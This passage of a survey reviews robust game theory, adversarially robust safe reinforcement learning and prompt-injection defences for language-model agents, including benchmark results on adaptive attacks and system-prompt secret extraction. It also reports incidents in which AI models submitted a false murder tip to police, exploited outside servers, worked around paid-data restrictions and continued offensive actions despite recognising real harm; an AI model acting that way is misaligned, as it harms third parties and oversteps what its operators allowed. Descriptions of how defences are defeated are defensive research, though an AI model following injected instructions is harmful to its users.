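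Neither edition included forged readings, because the programs were always given the true state of the grid. The voltage-control teams that Simin Li and colleagues tested faced false observations, but never together with changed solar output. False readings could be especially harmful to the contest programs, because all of the top ten in both 2020 tracks simulated actions before choosing one. The simulation starts from the current state of the grid, but in a real control room it would have to start from the estimated state. If an attacker had shifted the estimate by c without setting off the alarm, the programs would be testing their actions on a false state of the grid.

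## Games against an opponent when the odds are also uncertain

The organisers of the 2020 grid contest tested line cuts and unfamiliar energy mixes separately. Counter-terrorism planners have to deal with deliberate attack and uncertainty together, because their opponents adapt and there is little data on how an attack would unfold. For example, better protection against explosives may lead attackers to switch to biological agents. Nobody knows how likely that switch is, and experts who estimate it usually give a range. Kardeş (2005), in *Robust Stochastic Games and Applications to Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, proposed a model that includes both an adaptive opponent and uncertain probabilities.

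Kardeş started from stochastic games, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. A stochastic game is an MDP with several decision-makers. In each state, all players choose actions at the same time, and the combination of actions sets each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. In a robust stochastic game, the players know only that these rewards and probabilities lie in an uncertainty set. Gravell and colleagues had a similar aim in their work on linear games with random parameters, but they averaged over the unknown parameters instead of taking the worst case, as Kardeş did.

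### An agent and an interceptor

An invented game shows what goes wrong when a planner considers only one of the threats. An agent has to get past an interceptor, and each chooses left or right without seeing the other's choice. The agent succeeds with probability 0.2 if they choose the same side and 0.9 if they choose different sides. But the left route is poorly mapped, so if the agent chooses left and the interceptor chooses right, the probability of success may be as low as 0.5.

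A planner who trusts the nominal figures solves the ordinary game and picks a route by tossing a coin. If those figures are right, the agent succeeds with probability 0.55 whatever the interceptor does. But if the left route is bad, an interceptor that always waits on the right reduces this to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35.

Another planner allows for a bad left route but assumes, perhaps from past records, that the interceptor goes left half the time. Under that assumption, the agent succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35 if it goes left and 0.55 if it goes right, so it always goes right. An interceptor that notices this also goes right, and the agent then succeeds with probability 0.20.

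Let p be the probability that the agent goes left. If the interceptor goes left, the agent succeeds with probability 0.9 − 0.7p. If the interceptor goes right and the route is at its worst, the agent succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.3p. To guard against both threats, the agent chooses p to make the lower of these probabilities as high as possible. The lower one is highest when the two are equal, at p = 0.7, where both are 0.41.

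| Agent's policy | Good route, worst interceptor | Bad route, half-and-half interceptor | Bad route, worst interceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half and half | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Always right | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Left with probability 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The joint solution uses the doubtful route more often than the ordinary solution does. If the left route is bad, the right side is a better place for the interceptor to wait, and an agent that goes right then succeeds only one time in five.

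### A worst case for each player

Kardeş has each player minimise its own cost while assuming that the unknown data are as bad as possible for that player. Given the other players' strategies, player i's cost from state s satisfies

Vᵢ(s) = min over i's strategy of max over the uncertainty set of E[ cᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) ]

where cᵢ is the immediate cost and s′ the next state. A robust equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which every player's strategy solves this problem. Kardeş proved that such an equilibrium exists when the players use stationary strategies, which depend only on the current state. Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall (2011), in *Discounted Robust Stochastic Games and an Application to Queueing Control*, developed the theory further and applied it to a queue with a single server. They assume that nature draws the unknown data afresh at every visit to a state, so players cannot learn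 them from experience.

In the interceptor game, the agent's worst case on the left route is a success probability of 0.5, while the interceptor's is 0.9. In the robust equilibrium, the agent picks its route by coin toss and the interceptor goes left with probability 0.3. The agent counts on succeeding with probability at least 0.41, and the interceptor counts on holding that probability to at most 0.55. As Kardeş and colleagues point out, the players' worst-case values need not sum to zero even when one player's loss is the other's gain.

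The agent's 0.41 depends on the interceptor keeping to its equilibrium strategy. If the interceptor always goes right and the route is bad, the coin toss succeeds with a probability of only 0.35. This kind of equilibrium protects each player against errors in the data but not against an opponent that departs from the predicted strategy, so it does not provide a joint guarantee.

Kardeş's numerical evidence is preliminary. In a small example, the robust strategies saved a larger percentage in the worst case than they lost when the nominal data were correct. Uncertain costs also affected the game's value more than uncertain transitions did. The 2005 report leaves a case study of shoulder-fired missiles to later work. Kardeş later outlined another security application in *On discounted stochastic games with incomplete information on payoffs*.

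Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2020), brought the same model into reinforcement learning, where stochastic games are usually called Markov games. They were motivated by races between autonomous cars, where policies trained in a simulator often did badly on a real track. They describe nature as an extra player that opposes each agent separately and may choose different data against each. They prove that an equilibrium exists for finite games with closed and bounded uncertainty sets, and give one algorithm based on Q-learning and another that adjusts the policies directly.

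The second algorithm outperformed methods that ignore uncertainty in several cooperative and competitive tasks. But Zhang and colleagues present both algorithms for uncertain rewards only and treat the transition probabilities as exact. The experiments therefore give little evidence of how either algorithm would handle a car whose tyres grip less than expected. The Q-learning method is also proven to converge only under restrictive conditions, because each update generally requires finding an equilibrium of a game whose players have different interests.

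### Nature on the opponent's side

*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) calculates a guarantee that covers both an opponent and uncertain probabilities. Its models are stochastic games in which players move simultaneously and each next-state distribution is known only to belong to a set of possible distributions. The paper concentrates on interval games, where every transition probability has a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit must be above zero for any transition that can happen, so the model cannot represent uncertainty about whether a transition is possible.

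In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the robust value is the most that player 1 can guarantee against every opponent strategy and every allowed set of probabilities:

V = max over σ₁ of min over σ₂ of min over P of E[X]

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the players' strategies, P gives the transition probabilities, and X is what player 1 wants to maximise, such as the chance of reaching a target. The 0.41 in the interceptor game is a robust value.

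The opponent and nature both minimise the same quantity, so a single player can make both choices. To model this, He and Parker add an extra state after each pair of actions, where player 1 waits while the merged opponent picks the transition probabilities. The opponent needs to consider only the corner points of the allowed set, because the expected value is linear in the probabilities. The result is an ordinary finite game with the same value as the robust one, and existing methods can solve it.

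A program does not have to construct the larger game. It can work from the robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over σ₁ of min over σ₂ of Σ σ₁(a)σ₂(b) { r(s, a, b) + min over p in P(s, a, b) of Σ p(s′)V(s′) }

For each pair of actions a and b, the program finds the worst probabilities much as Suilen and colleagues' procedure does for a single agent. The results form a table like the interceptor's, and linear programming finds the best random mix of actions. The program repeats this for every state until the values settle. He and Parker acknowledge that this stopping rule does not guarantee the computed value is within a stated error of the true value.

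They also prove that the value is the same whether nature chooses before or after the players. This depends on rectangularity, which lets nature choose separately for each state and pair of actions. Suppose a crosswind lowers the interceptor game's 0.9 to 0.5 on one side, but nobody knows which. An agent that learns the wind direction before choosing can guarantee 0.41, while an agent that doesn't can guarantee only 0.35. A rectangular model lets the wind be bad on both sides at once, which a real wind couldn't be, so the value is 0.35 in either order.

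### When no strategy is right in every world

For players whose interests are not directly opposed, He and Parker use a stricter equilibrium than Kardeş does. It requires that no player can gain by changing strategy under any allowed set of probabilities. Such an equilibrium may not exist, even if the game has an equilibrium under each set of probabilities taken separately.

Their counterexample needs only one player's decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one action succeeds with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8 and another with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. The player should take the first action if the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, but the second if they are 0.4 and 0.6, so no fixed mix of the two is best in both cases. Taking the first action with probability 0.6 comes closest, since the player could then never gain more than 0.12 by switching. Kardeş's definition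 avoids this difficulty because the player takes the second action, which succeeds with probability at least 0.5.

He and Parker state that in zero-sum games the strict equilibrium coincides with the strategies that achieve the robust value. The interceptor game contradicts this if "any allowed set of probabilities" is taken literally. In the joint solution, the interceptor goes left with probability 0.3. If the left route is good, the agent succeeds with probability 0.61 but could raise this to 0.69 by always going left, so the joint solution is not an equilibrium in that case. The guaranteed 0.41 still holds, because it requires only that the agent cannot do worse.

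Nature also needs a different goal when there are no direct opponents. In He and Parker's method, nature minimises the players' total reward, but the probabilities that do this may not be the worst for each player. Their algorithm first finds equilibria of the game with nature as a third player. It then calculates the most that either original player could gain by deviating under any allowed probabilities, and discards the equilibria where that gain is too large. If none remain, it returns no answer.

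### Benchmark results

He and Parker added their method to PRISM-games, a program for verifying games, and compared the robust calculations with ordinary ones on existing benchmarks. On the zero-sum problems, the robust calculations took at most twice as long. The method handled games with over two million states, and nearly all the tests finished within two hours. On one large model of a wireless protocol, the robust calculation was slightly faster than the ordinary one because its values converged sooner.

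Problems with separate interests took much longer to solve. A robot coordination problem with 20,450 states took 9 seconds to solve in its ordinary form and 2,896 seconds in its robust form. The largest such game solved within two hours had about 413,000 states.

The next table shows how much the guaranteed chance of success fell when every uncertain probability could be off by up to 0.01. In the robot tasks, one robot must reach its goal without crashing while a second robot opposes it. In the radio tasks, a user must get at least half of its messages past a jammer.

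| Task | Exact probabilities | Uncertain probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, small grid, 4 moves | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Robot, medium grid, 8 moves | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Robot, large grid, 12 moves | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Radio, 6 time slots | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Radio, 12 time slots | 0.77 | 0.71 |

An error of one percentage point per transition leads to a loss of ten points over 12 moves. The opponent can steer the game towards states where errors do the most harm, and nature can apply the worst error at every transition.

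When the robot minimised its expected cost of reaching the goal, the reported cost on the large grid fell from 13.15 to 12.84 once the probabilities became uncertain. A worst-case cost could not be lower than the nominal cost, because the uncertainty set includes the nominal probabilities. In these cost problems, the probabilities seem to have been chosen in the robot's favour, so the figures look like best-case costs, not guarantees.

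### Separate worst cases for safety and reward

An agent can have a high guaranteed reward and still be unsafe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) require an agent under attack to obey a safety limit at every step and to do its task as well as possible. They use a separate adversary for each requirement, because the disturbance that most threatens safety may not be the one that most harms performance. For example, slowing a racing car worsens its lap time but may make it safer, whereas pushing it towards the edge of the track threatens its safety.

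Whether an agent can stay safe depends on what an adversary can do as well as on the agent's present state. Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 12 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. It needs 18 metres to stop. If an adversary can reduce the braking to 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 24 metres. When the car is 20 metres from the wall, it has not crashed, but the adversary can already force it to.

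The states from which some policy can keep the agent safe forever, whatever the adversary does, make up the robust invariant set. Li and colleagues find it with a safety value. Let h(x) be the margin of safety in state x, which is negative when the agent breaks the limit. The safety value is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it acts as safely as possible against the worst adversary:

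S(x) = min { h(x), max over u of min over a of S(x′) }

Here u is the agent's action, a is the adversary's, and x′ is the next state. The robust invariant set contains every state where S(x) is at least zero. Unlike an ordinary value function, S does not add up rewards over time, so a safe period cannot make up for a crash.

The method trains two policies together. The safety policy tries to maximise S. Inside the robust invariant set, the task policy maximises its worst-case reward using only actions that keep the agent in the set. Outside it, the task policy copies the safety policy, because the adversary can force a violation and the agent can only limit it. Li and colleagues prove that both policies converge to the optimal ones when the states and actions are finite and the dynamics are deterministic.

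Treating model errors as disturbances too allows a joint guarantee if the permitted disturbance is large enough for both threats together. For example, a car travelling at 12 metres per second that brakes at 4 metres per second squared stops in 18 metres. If worn brakes reduce its braking by 1 metre per second squared, it needs 24 metres, and if an adversary reduces it by another 1, it needs 36. A car designed to allow for only one of these losses would start braking too late if both occurred.

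For larger problems, Li and colleagues use a method called DRAC, which replaces the exact calculations with neural networks. They tested it on a cart with a pole, a racing car and a two-legged walker. DRAC and a variant without the reward adversary were the only methods that stayed within the safety limits in all three scenarios: no attack, an attack on safety and an attack on reward. Two existing safe-learning methods stayed within the limits without disturbances but exceeded them under attack.

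The attackers in these tests came from DRAC's own training. A new attacker trained against the finished policy might do more damage, as happened with KataGo. The tests support the approach, but the trained agents have no guarantee because the convergence proof does not cover the neural networks.

### Learning unknown dynamics under attack

DRAC learns from experience without estimating how much it still doesn't know about the dynamics. RH-UCRL, which Curi, Bogunovic and Krause published in 2021, keeps such an estimate and uses it to decide what to try next. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, add a safety constraint and call the result RHC-UCRL. The next state is

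s′ = f(s, a, ā) + noise

where a is the agent's action, ā is the adversary's, and f is unknown. The algorithm fits a model to past data and surrounds its predictions with a confidence band. Each training episode then has four steps:

1. The algorithm chooses the agent's policy by assuming the most favourable dynamics within the band but the worst adversary.
2. It chooses an adversary for that policy by assuming the least favourable dynamics within the band.
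3. It runs both policies in the real environment and records what happens.
4. It refits the model, and the band narrows where there are new data.

The optimism in step 1 makes the agent explore. If a promising plan relies on favourable dynamics that aren't real, trying it produces the data that correct the model. Unlike He and Parker's method, RHC-UCRL gradually removes model error by learning, and during training it assumes the error is harmless. Its guarantee does not cover a later change in the dynamics.

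The expected safety score over an episode, u, must be at least b against every adversary. Adding a multiple of the safety score to the reward, the usual approach in safe reinforcement learning, fails here. Suppose one attack results in a reward of 2 and a safety score of 10, while another results in a reward of 10 and a safety score of 2. The sum is 12 under either attack, although the worst reward and the worst safety score are both 2.

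Ganguly and colleagues instead subtract a penalty λ · max(b − u, 0) from the reward. With b = 5 and a large λ, the second attack causes a heavy loss, so the agent learns to prevent it. Once the policy is safe against every adversary, the penalty is zero and the adversary can only attack the reward.

Their guarantees concern two totals over T episodes. Regret adds up how far the worst-case reward of each episode's policy falls below that of the best safe policy. Violation adds up how far the safety score falls below b, without letting safe episodes cancel unsafe ones. With high probability, and up to a constant factor, the limits are

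regret: (Lᵣ + λLᵤ) · βᴴ Cᴴ H^1.5 √(TΓ)

violation: Lᵤ(1 + α) · βᴴ Cᴴ H^1.5 √(TΓ)

H is the number of steps in an episode, β sets the width of the confidence band, and Γ measures how hard the dynamics are to learn. Lᵣ and Lᵤ limit how sharply the reward and safety score change with the state and actions. C does the same for the dynamics, the policies and the model's uncertainty. α shrinks as λ grows.

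The proof assumes that all these functions are smooth in this sense, that the noise is independent with thin tails, and that the agent knows the reward and safety functions. It also assumes that, with high probability, the confidence band contains the true dynamics throughout training, which is hard to check for neural networks.

Ganguly and colleagues conclude that average regret and violation both go to zero if βᴴ√Γ grows more slowly than √T. But they let the penalty grow as λ = T^κ, with κ between 0 and 1/2, and λ appears in the regret bound. The regret result therefore needs a stricter condition, that βᴴ√Γ grows more slowly than T^(1/2 − κ). A smaller κ improves the regret bound but allows more violation, because α includes a term that can grow like T^(1 − κ). If β and Γ stayed constant, the best balance would be κ = 1/4, where both bounds grow like T^(3/4). Making the bound on the average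 ten times smaller would then take ten thousand times as many episodes.

The violation total also counts only violations against the adversary that the algorithm chose in each episode, although the original problem requires safety against every adversary. The chosen adversary attacks a combination of reward and safety under the learned model, so a different adversary might cause a larger violation.

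The experiments covered two standard tasks and compared RHC-UCRL only with RH-UCRL. On CartPole, RHC-UCRL came close to the maximum reward of 500 after about 4,000 episodes and kept its cost below the limit. RH-UCRL earned slightly less and persistently exceeded the limit from about episode 1,000. On Pendulum, RH-UCRL earned more reward but was unsafe throughout the evaluation, while RHC-UCRL stayed safe.

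Li and colleagues studied a version of safety constraints under an explicit adversary in 2023, though Ganguly and colleagues believe their own, newer study is the first. The newer study adds limits on regret and constraint violation during learning, and its constraint applies to the episode's total instead of to every step.

### The price of covering both threats

In the interceptor game, if the interceptor knows the agent's policy, the joint solution does better on average than a coin toss only when the left route has more than a 70 per cent chance of being bad. The joint solution may be needlessly cautious if the attacker cannot influence the route and someone can estimate its condition.

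He and Parker's program can also calculate the value when nature sides with player 1 instead of the attacker. Comparing this upper figure with the guarantee shows how much the result depends on assuming that nature helps the attacker. If the two are far apart, better data on the transition probabilities may help more than a better strategy.

Collecting that data can require many observations, because the probabilities may differ for every pair of actions. If each player has ten actions, each state has a hundred pairs. Estimating a single probability near one half to within 0.01, at 95 per cent confidence, takes about 9,600 observations. Designers can manage with fewer if they know that the same physical error, such as a slipping wheel, affects many pairs in the same way.

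RHC-UCRL uses a smooth model to generalise from one state to another, but its bounds contain a factor Cᴴ, which grows exponentially with the episode length H. C is at least 2 even if the dynamics do not magnify small differences between states, so Cᴴ is over a million for an episode of 20 steps, and a CartPole episode can last 500. The theorem describes what happens after a very large number of episodes and cannot be used to estimate how many a real task needs.

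He and Parker's method gives usable numbers, but only for two players or two coalitions and for games small enough to list every state. The number of actions affected its running time more than the number of states did. DRAC and RHC-UCRL can handle continuous states by using neural networks, but as a result they give no guarantee for the particular policy they produce.

All of these methods also assume that the agent sees the true state. The interceptor can choose where to wait, and the adversaries in DRAC and RHC-UCRL can push a cart, but none of them can falsify the agent's map or its reading of the cart's position. The guarantees therefore would not cover the false gauge at the river crossing. A designer could let the opponent falsify readings, but the game would then be only partially observable and far harder to solve.

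## Language-model agents facing unfamiliar tasks and injected instructions

The methods for games start from a list of the opponent's possible moves. Nobody can write such a list for a language-model agent, because an opponent can put any text into an email or a web page. The agent carries out a user's request, such as booking a trip, by calling tools, which are programs that search the web, open files, send messages or make payments. It reads what each tool returns before choosing the next call.

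In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text the agent will read, hoping that the agent follows them instead of the user's request. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to a basic weakness of current models, which do not reliably separate trusted instructions from the other text they read.

Unfamiliar but harmless content reaches an agent through the same channel as injected instructions. A hotel may ask guests to reply with a code, or a to-do list may include a job unlike any in the agent's training. The agent has to follow some unexpected requests to do legitimate work, but an attacker can take it over if it follows all of them.

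### Why text has no agreed uncertainty set

For images, designers assume that an attacker can change each pixel only slightly, so that the picture still shows the same thing. With text, the size of a change is not a reliable guide to how much the meaning changes. Deleting "not" from "do not pay this invoice" reverses the instruction, while two requests for the same payment may have no words in common. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) add in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* that the same sentence can be harmless or malicious depending on what the user asked for. For example, "Send the report to the address below" may be part of the job or an attempt to steal the report.

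Databases once had a similar problem, because attackers could type commands into web forms. Programmers solved it by setting the structure of each database query before adding the user's input. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that this solution does not work for language-model agents because ordinary language, unlike a database language, has no grammar that distinguishes commands from data.

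Threat models for these agents therefore specify the attacker's access but don't limit what text the attacker can plant. In the benchmark from *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, June 2026), the attacker can write in at least one place that the agent will read, and learns only whether the planted text worked. The attacker doesn't know the user's request or which defence is in place.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. It is an average over the texts tried, not a robust guarantee. If 300 attacks all fail, the true success rate for attacks drawn in the same way is below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This bound does not apply to attacks designed later to get past that defence.

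### Failures without an attacker

Language models also fail when nobody is attacking them, and a single test run can miss these failures. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested agents that interpret satellite images by asking each model the same 226 questions three times. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the right answer in 89 per cent of runs and was right all three times on 85 per cent of the questions. For the much weaker GPT-6 Luna, the figures were 40 and 19 per cent. Among the six leading models, the gap between these two measures was 6.8 points on mapping questions but only 2.4 on questions they could answer by calculating from recorded data.

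Agents can also do harm on ordinary websites. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes several unintended actions by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. In one automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it used the police form to report having seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

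An Anthropic model sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia police, who criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police system flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. In other cases, Claude models exploited flaws in outside servers or worked around restrictions to get data available only for a fee. Anthropic then turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

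A model may also recognise that conditions have changed and continue anyway. Anthropic examined separate incidents in which its models took harmful actions during cybersecurity exercises. Its researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 then acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still took offensive actions. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack.

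### Fixed and adaptive attacks

AutoDojo builds on two earlier benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, in which agents handle simulated bank accounts, messages, travel bookings, shopping and software projects. Those benchmarks use the same hand-written attack against every defence. In AutoDojo, a language model adapts the planted text to each defended agent over six rounds. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences with five models.

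PIGuard, a classifier that screens text for injected instructions, stopped every fixed attack, but 28.0 per cent of adaptive attacks succeeded when the agent was GPT-4o-mini. Two other filters also protected less well against adaptive attacks, with attack success rising from 12.6 to 33.4 per cent for DataFilter and from 7.2 to 15.4 per cent for ProtectAI. When the agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, only 4.6 per cent of adaptive attacks got past PIGuard.

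A good score against fixed attacks may also be due to the model rather than the defence. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time without any defence, so a filter that did nothing would still have appeared to work very well.

Six rounds is a modest effort, and a stronger attacker can do more damage. Narisetty and colleagues report that Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve published defences. For most of these defences, the reported attack success rate had been near zero. The adapted attacks raised it above 90 per cent for most of the twelve.

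Repeated attempts also help the attacker. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. Attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time after one attempt, 33.6 per cent after ten and 63.0 per cent after a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of succeeding, the figure after a hundred would be over 99 per cent, so some situations seem much harder to attack than others. The single-attempt figure still greatly understates the risk from a persistent attacker.

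In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested much longer attacks in April 2026. The attacks came from a user trying to make a chatbot reveal three secrets stored in its instructions, not from planted web content. They compared nine configurations, one with no defence. An automated attacker made ten attempts per round and learned from the replies.

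| Defence | Round in which it failed |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's input | 39 |
| Added security rules | 49 |
| Tags marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Ranking instructions by priority | 247 |
| Security rules at both the start and the end | 277 |
| Filtering the output | none in 500 |
| All of these together | none in 500 |

Defences tended to fail suddenly, leaking nothing or only fragments for many rounds and then revealing the secrets in a single reply. A 25-round test would have missed all five failures in the table.

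The output filter is ordinary program code that blocks any reply containing text from the chatbot's instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the two configurations that included the filter, although they describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would total 30,000. The result is partly due to the test's design, because the filter and the leak score both check for exact matches. A secret disclosed in altered form could have passed the filter, and the score would not have counted it.

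They conclude that every defence relying on the model itself eventually broke, but one of their results complicates this. When they removed the output filter from the combined defence, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted some text. The worst leak scored 0.1 on a scale where each secret counts for 0.3, so the remaining layers still protected all three secrets. Those layers also included some fixed rules for screening input. Most of the team works at Swept AI, a company the paper recommends for verifying such defences.

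### A detector on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

These tests vary the attack but not how familiar the tasks are. Liu and colleagues varied both in August 2026, with a detector called CAD that removes suspicious sentences before the agent reads them. It represents each sentence s in a document by two lists of numbers:

φ(s)  and  φ(request + document) − φ(request + document without s)

Here φ is a language model that turns text into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning. The first list describes the sentence alone, and the second describes what the sentence adds, given the user's request and the rest of the document. A small neural network uses both to estimate the probability that the sentence is malicious. CAD removes the sentence if that probability exceeds a threshold, normally 0.5.

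A language model generated the training examples after seeing samples of AgentDojo's banking, messaging and travel tasks, so AgentDojo is the familiar benchmark. AgentDyn is unfamiliar because it has new tools, tasks and attack goals in software projects, shopping and daily life. It is also harder in general, since even an undefended agent completes fewer of its tasks than of AgentDojo's.

The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini as percentages. Usefulness is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes when not under attack. Progent and DRIFT limit the agent's actions, while PIGuard and CAD look for malicious text.

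| Defence | AgentDojo: usefulness | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | AgentDyn: usefulness | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 59.6 | 52.5 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 35.1 |
| PIGuard | 44.5 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 20.0 | 4.2 | 17.8 |
| Progent | 62.0 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 6.7 | 10.3 | 8.2 |
| DRIFT | 49.1 | 2.5 | 6.1 | 18.3 | 3.4 | 9.9 |
| CAD | 57.6 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 36.7 | 3.5 | 8.6 |

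Relative to an undefended agent, CAD cuts the success rate of adaptive attacks by 85 per cent on familiar tasks and by 75 per cent on the unfamiliar tasks in AgentDyn. The success rates with CAD are similar, at 8.0 per cent on familiar tasks and 8.6 per cent on unfamiliar ones, because adaptive attacks succeed less often on AgentDyn even without a defence.

The CAD detector's effect on the agent's usefulness differs between the two benchmarks. Under adaptive attack on AgentDojo, the agent completes 49.1 per cent of the user's tasks with CAD and 42.1 per cent without it. On AgentDyn, CAD reduces the number of successful attacks, but the agent completes only 18.5 per cent of the user's tasks with it, compared with 30.3 per cent without it.

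As in the river crossing, the two threats together lower the score of the agent with CAD by more than the sum of their separate effects. Its score is 57.6 per cent on familiar tasks without an attack. It falls by 8.5 points under adaptive attacks alone and by 20.9 on unfamiliar tasks alone, a sum of 29.4, but by 39.1 when both are present. For an undefended agent, the combined loss is 35.5 points, less than the sum of 42.8.

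A stricter threshold appears to reduce usefulness sharply on unfamiliar tasks. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25, so that CAD removed more sentences, adaptive attack success on AgentDyn fell from 8.6 to 6.9 per cent and usefulness halved, from 36.7 to 18.3 per cent. However, usefulness also fell, to 23.3 per cent, when they raised the threshold to 0.75, although CAD then removes fewer sentences and should interfere less.

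Chance probably explains much of this. Judging by the scores, AgentDyn has only 20 tasks in each of its three areas, so one task changes the average by 1.7 points. The 36.7 per cent at the normal threshold may be lucky, and if so, CAD's real lead over DRIFT is smaller than the table shows. On AgentDojo, usefulness stayed between 57 and 60 per cent at all three thresholds.

Adversarial training gives clearer evidence of the cost. It minimises

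α × (error on disguised attacks) + (1 − α) × (error on the original examples)

where the disguised attacks are paraphrases written by a language model. A larger α gives them more weight. The next table shows the results against adaptive attacks, again in per cent. The rows with α above zero are averages over three training runs.

| α | AgentDojo: usefulness | Attack success | AgentDyn: usefulness | Attack success |
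|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.6 | 8.0 | 36.7 | 8.6 |
| 0.01 | 50.5 | 3.8 | 26.1 | 6.5 |
| 0.05 | 41.7 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

On AgentDojo, an α of 0.05 stops every adaptive attack and keeps almost two thirds of an undefended agent's usefulness, but on unfamiliar tasks the same detector leaves the agent nearly useless. A designer who tested only on AgentDojo might choose this α without seeing the problem. Similarly, the hardened image classifiers' scores on familiar pictures did not reveal the damage elsewhere.

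CAD works better with a milder setting of α = 0.01, beating both Progent and DRIFT on AgentDyn in usefulness and in resistance to adaptive attacks. Liu and colleagues advise choosing α separately for each area of use, using test tasks from that area. This is sensible when the designer knows what the agent will be doing, but it helps little with unexpected tasks.

Training on shifted versions of the number lists, without writing any real text, gave similar results. A limit on changes to those numbers would be an uncertainty set like those used for images, so Liu and colleagues suggest that methods for proving image classifiers robust might apply here. But a paraphrase with the same meaning could change the numbers by more than the limit, and the proof would not cover it.

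### Adversarial and unfamiliar text across 121 models

Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, compared the robustness of 121 language models, rather than defences, to the two threats. The adversarial test altered wording to cause mistakes in tasks such as judging sentiment, and the out-of-distribution test used reviews rewritten in unusual styles or with typing errors. The two scores had a correlation of 0.75 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 0.83).

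Models that did better on one test usually did better on the other, perhaps because more capable models read all kinds of text better. The correlation falls to about 0.5 among the 20 models with the best overall scores, though some decline is normal when the models compared are more alike. Both tests use fixed text and simple classification tasks, so they do not show how an agent with tools would respond to unfamiliar work or to an attacker who adapts.

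The relation also depends on what counts as an attack. Deniz and colleagues separately measured resistance to jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model break its safety rules. Grok 3 scored 89.6 on unfamiliar text and 47.4 on jailbreak resistance, while Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.1 and 98.8. Choosing between them by the first score alone would therefore favor the model that was much easier to jailbreak.

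### Limits on what the agent may do

Detectors have to recognise an attack, so they can fail when either the attack or the innocent text is unfamiliar. The alternative is to let the agent read anything but limit its actions. Ordinary program code between the model and its tools checks every call against a set of rules. Narisetty and colleagues relate this to older ideas in computer security, such as giving a program only the permissions it needs and preventing untrusted data from authorising an important action.

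Such rules can provide a guarantee without an uncertainty set for text. Let q be the user's request, t everything the agent reads while carrying it out, and A(q) the actions that the rules permit. If A(q) depends only on q, then

largest loss over all texts t ≤ largest loss from actions in A(q)

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an electricity bill of about £80, and the rules allow one payment of at most £200 to the company's saved account. A misprinted or forged bill could make the agent overpay, but by no more than about £120. The same limit holds if the bill has an unfamiliar layout and an attacker has also altered it. The limit is therefore a joint guarantee, provided that the code enforces the rules correctly and the user's request is genuine.

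The test results fit this reasoning. Across familiar and unfamiliar tasks and fixed and adaptive attacks, attack success ranged from 7.8 to 10.3 per cent against Progent and from 0 to 26.7 per cent against PIGuard. In Narisetty and colleagues' own small test with an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, Progent cut attack success from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack adapted to Progent succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time. The adapted attack used a single hand-written template, so a better one might still get through.

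Some attacks on Progent still succeed because a permitted action can serve the attacker. Some of these defences also include a language model, which can make mistakes. DRIFT uses one to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. Ma and colleagues more than doubled the success rate of attacks against it by adapting them, although only to 6.4 per cent with GPT-4o-mini. They found that CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of information came from, was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models.

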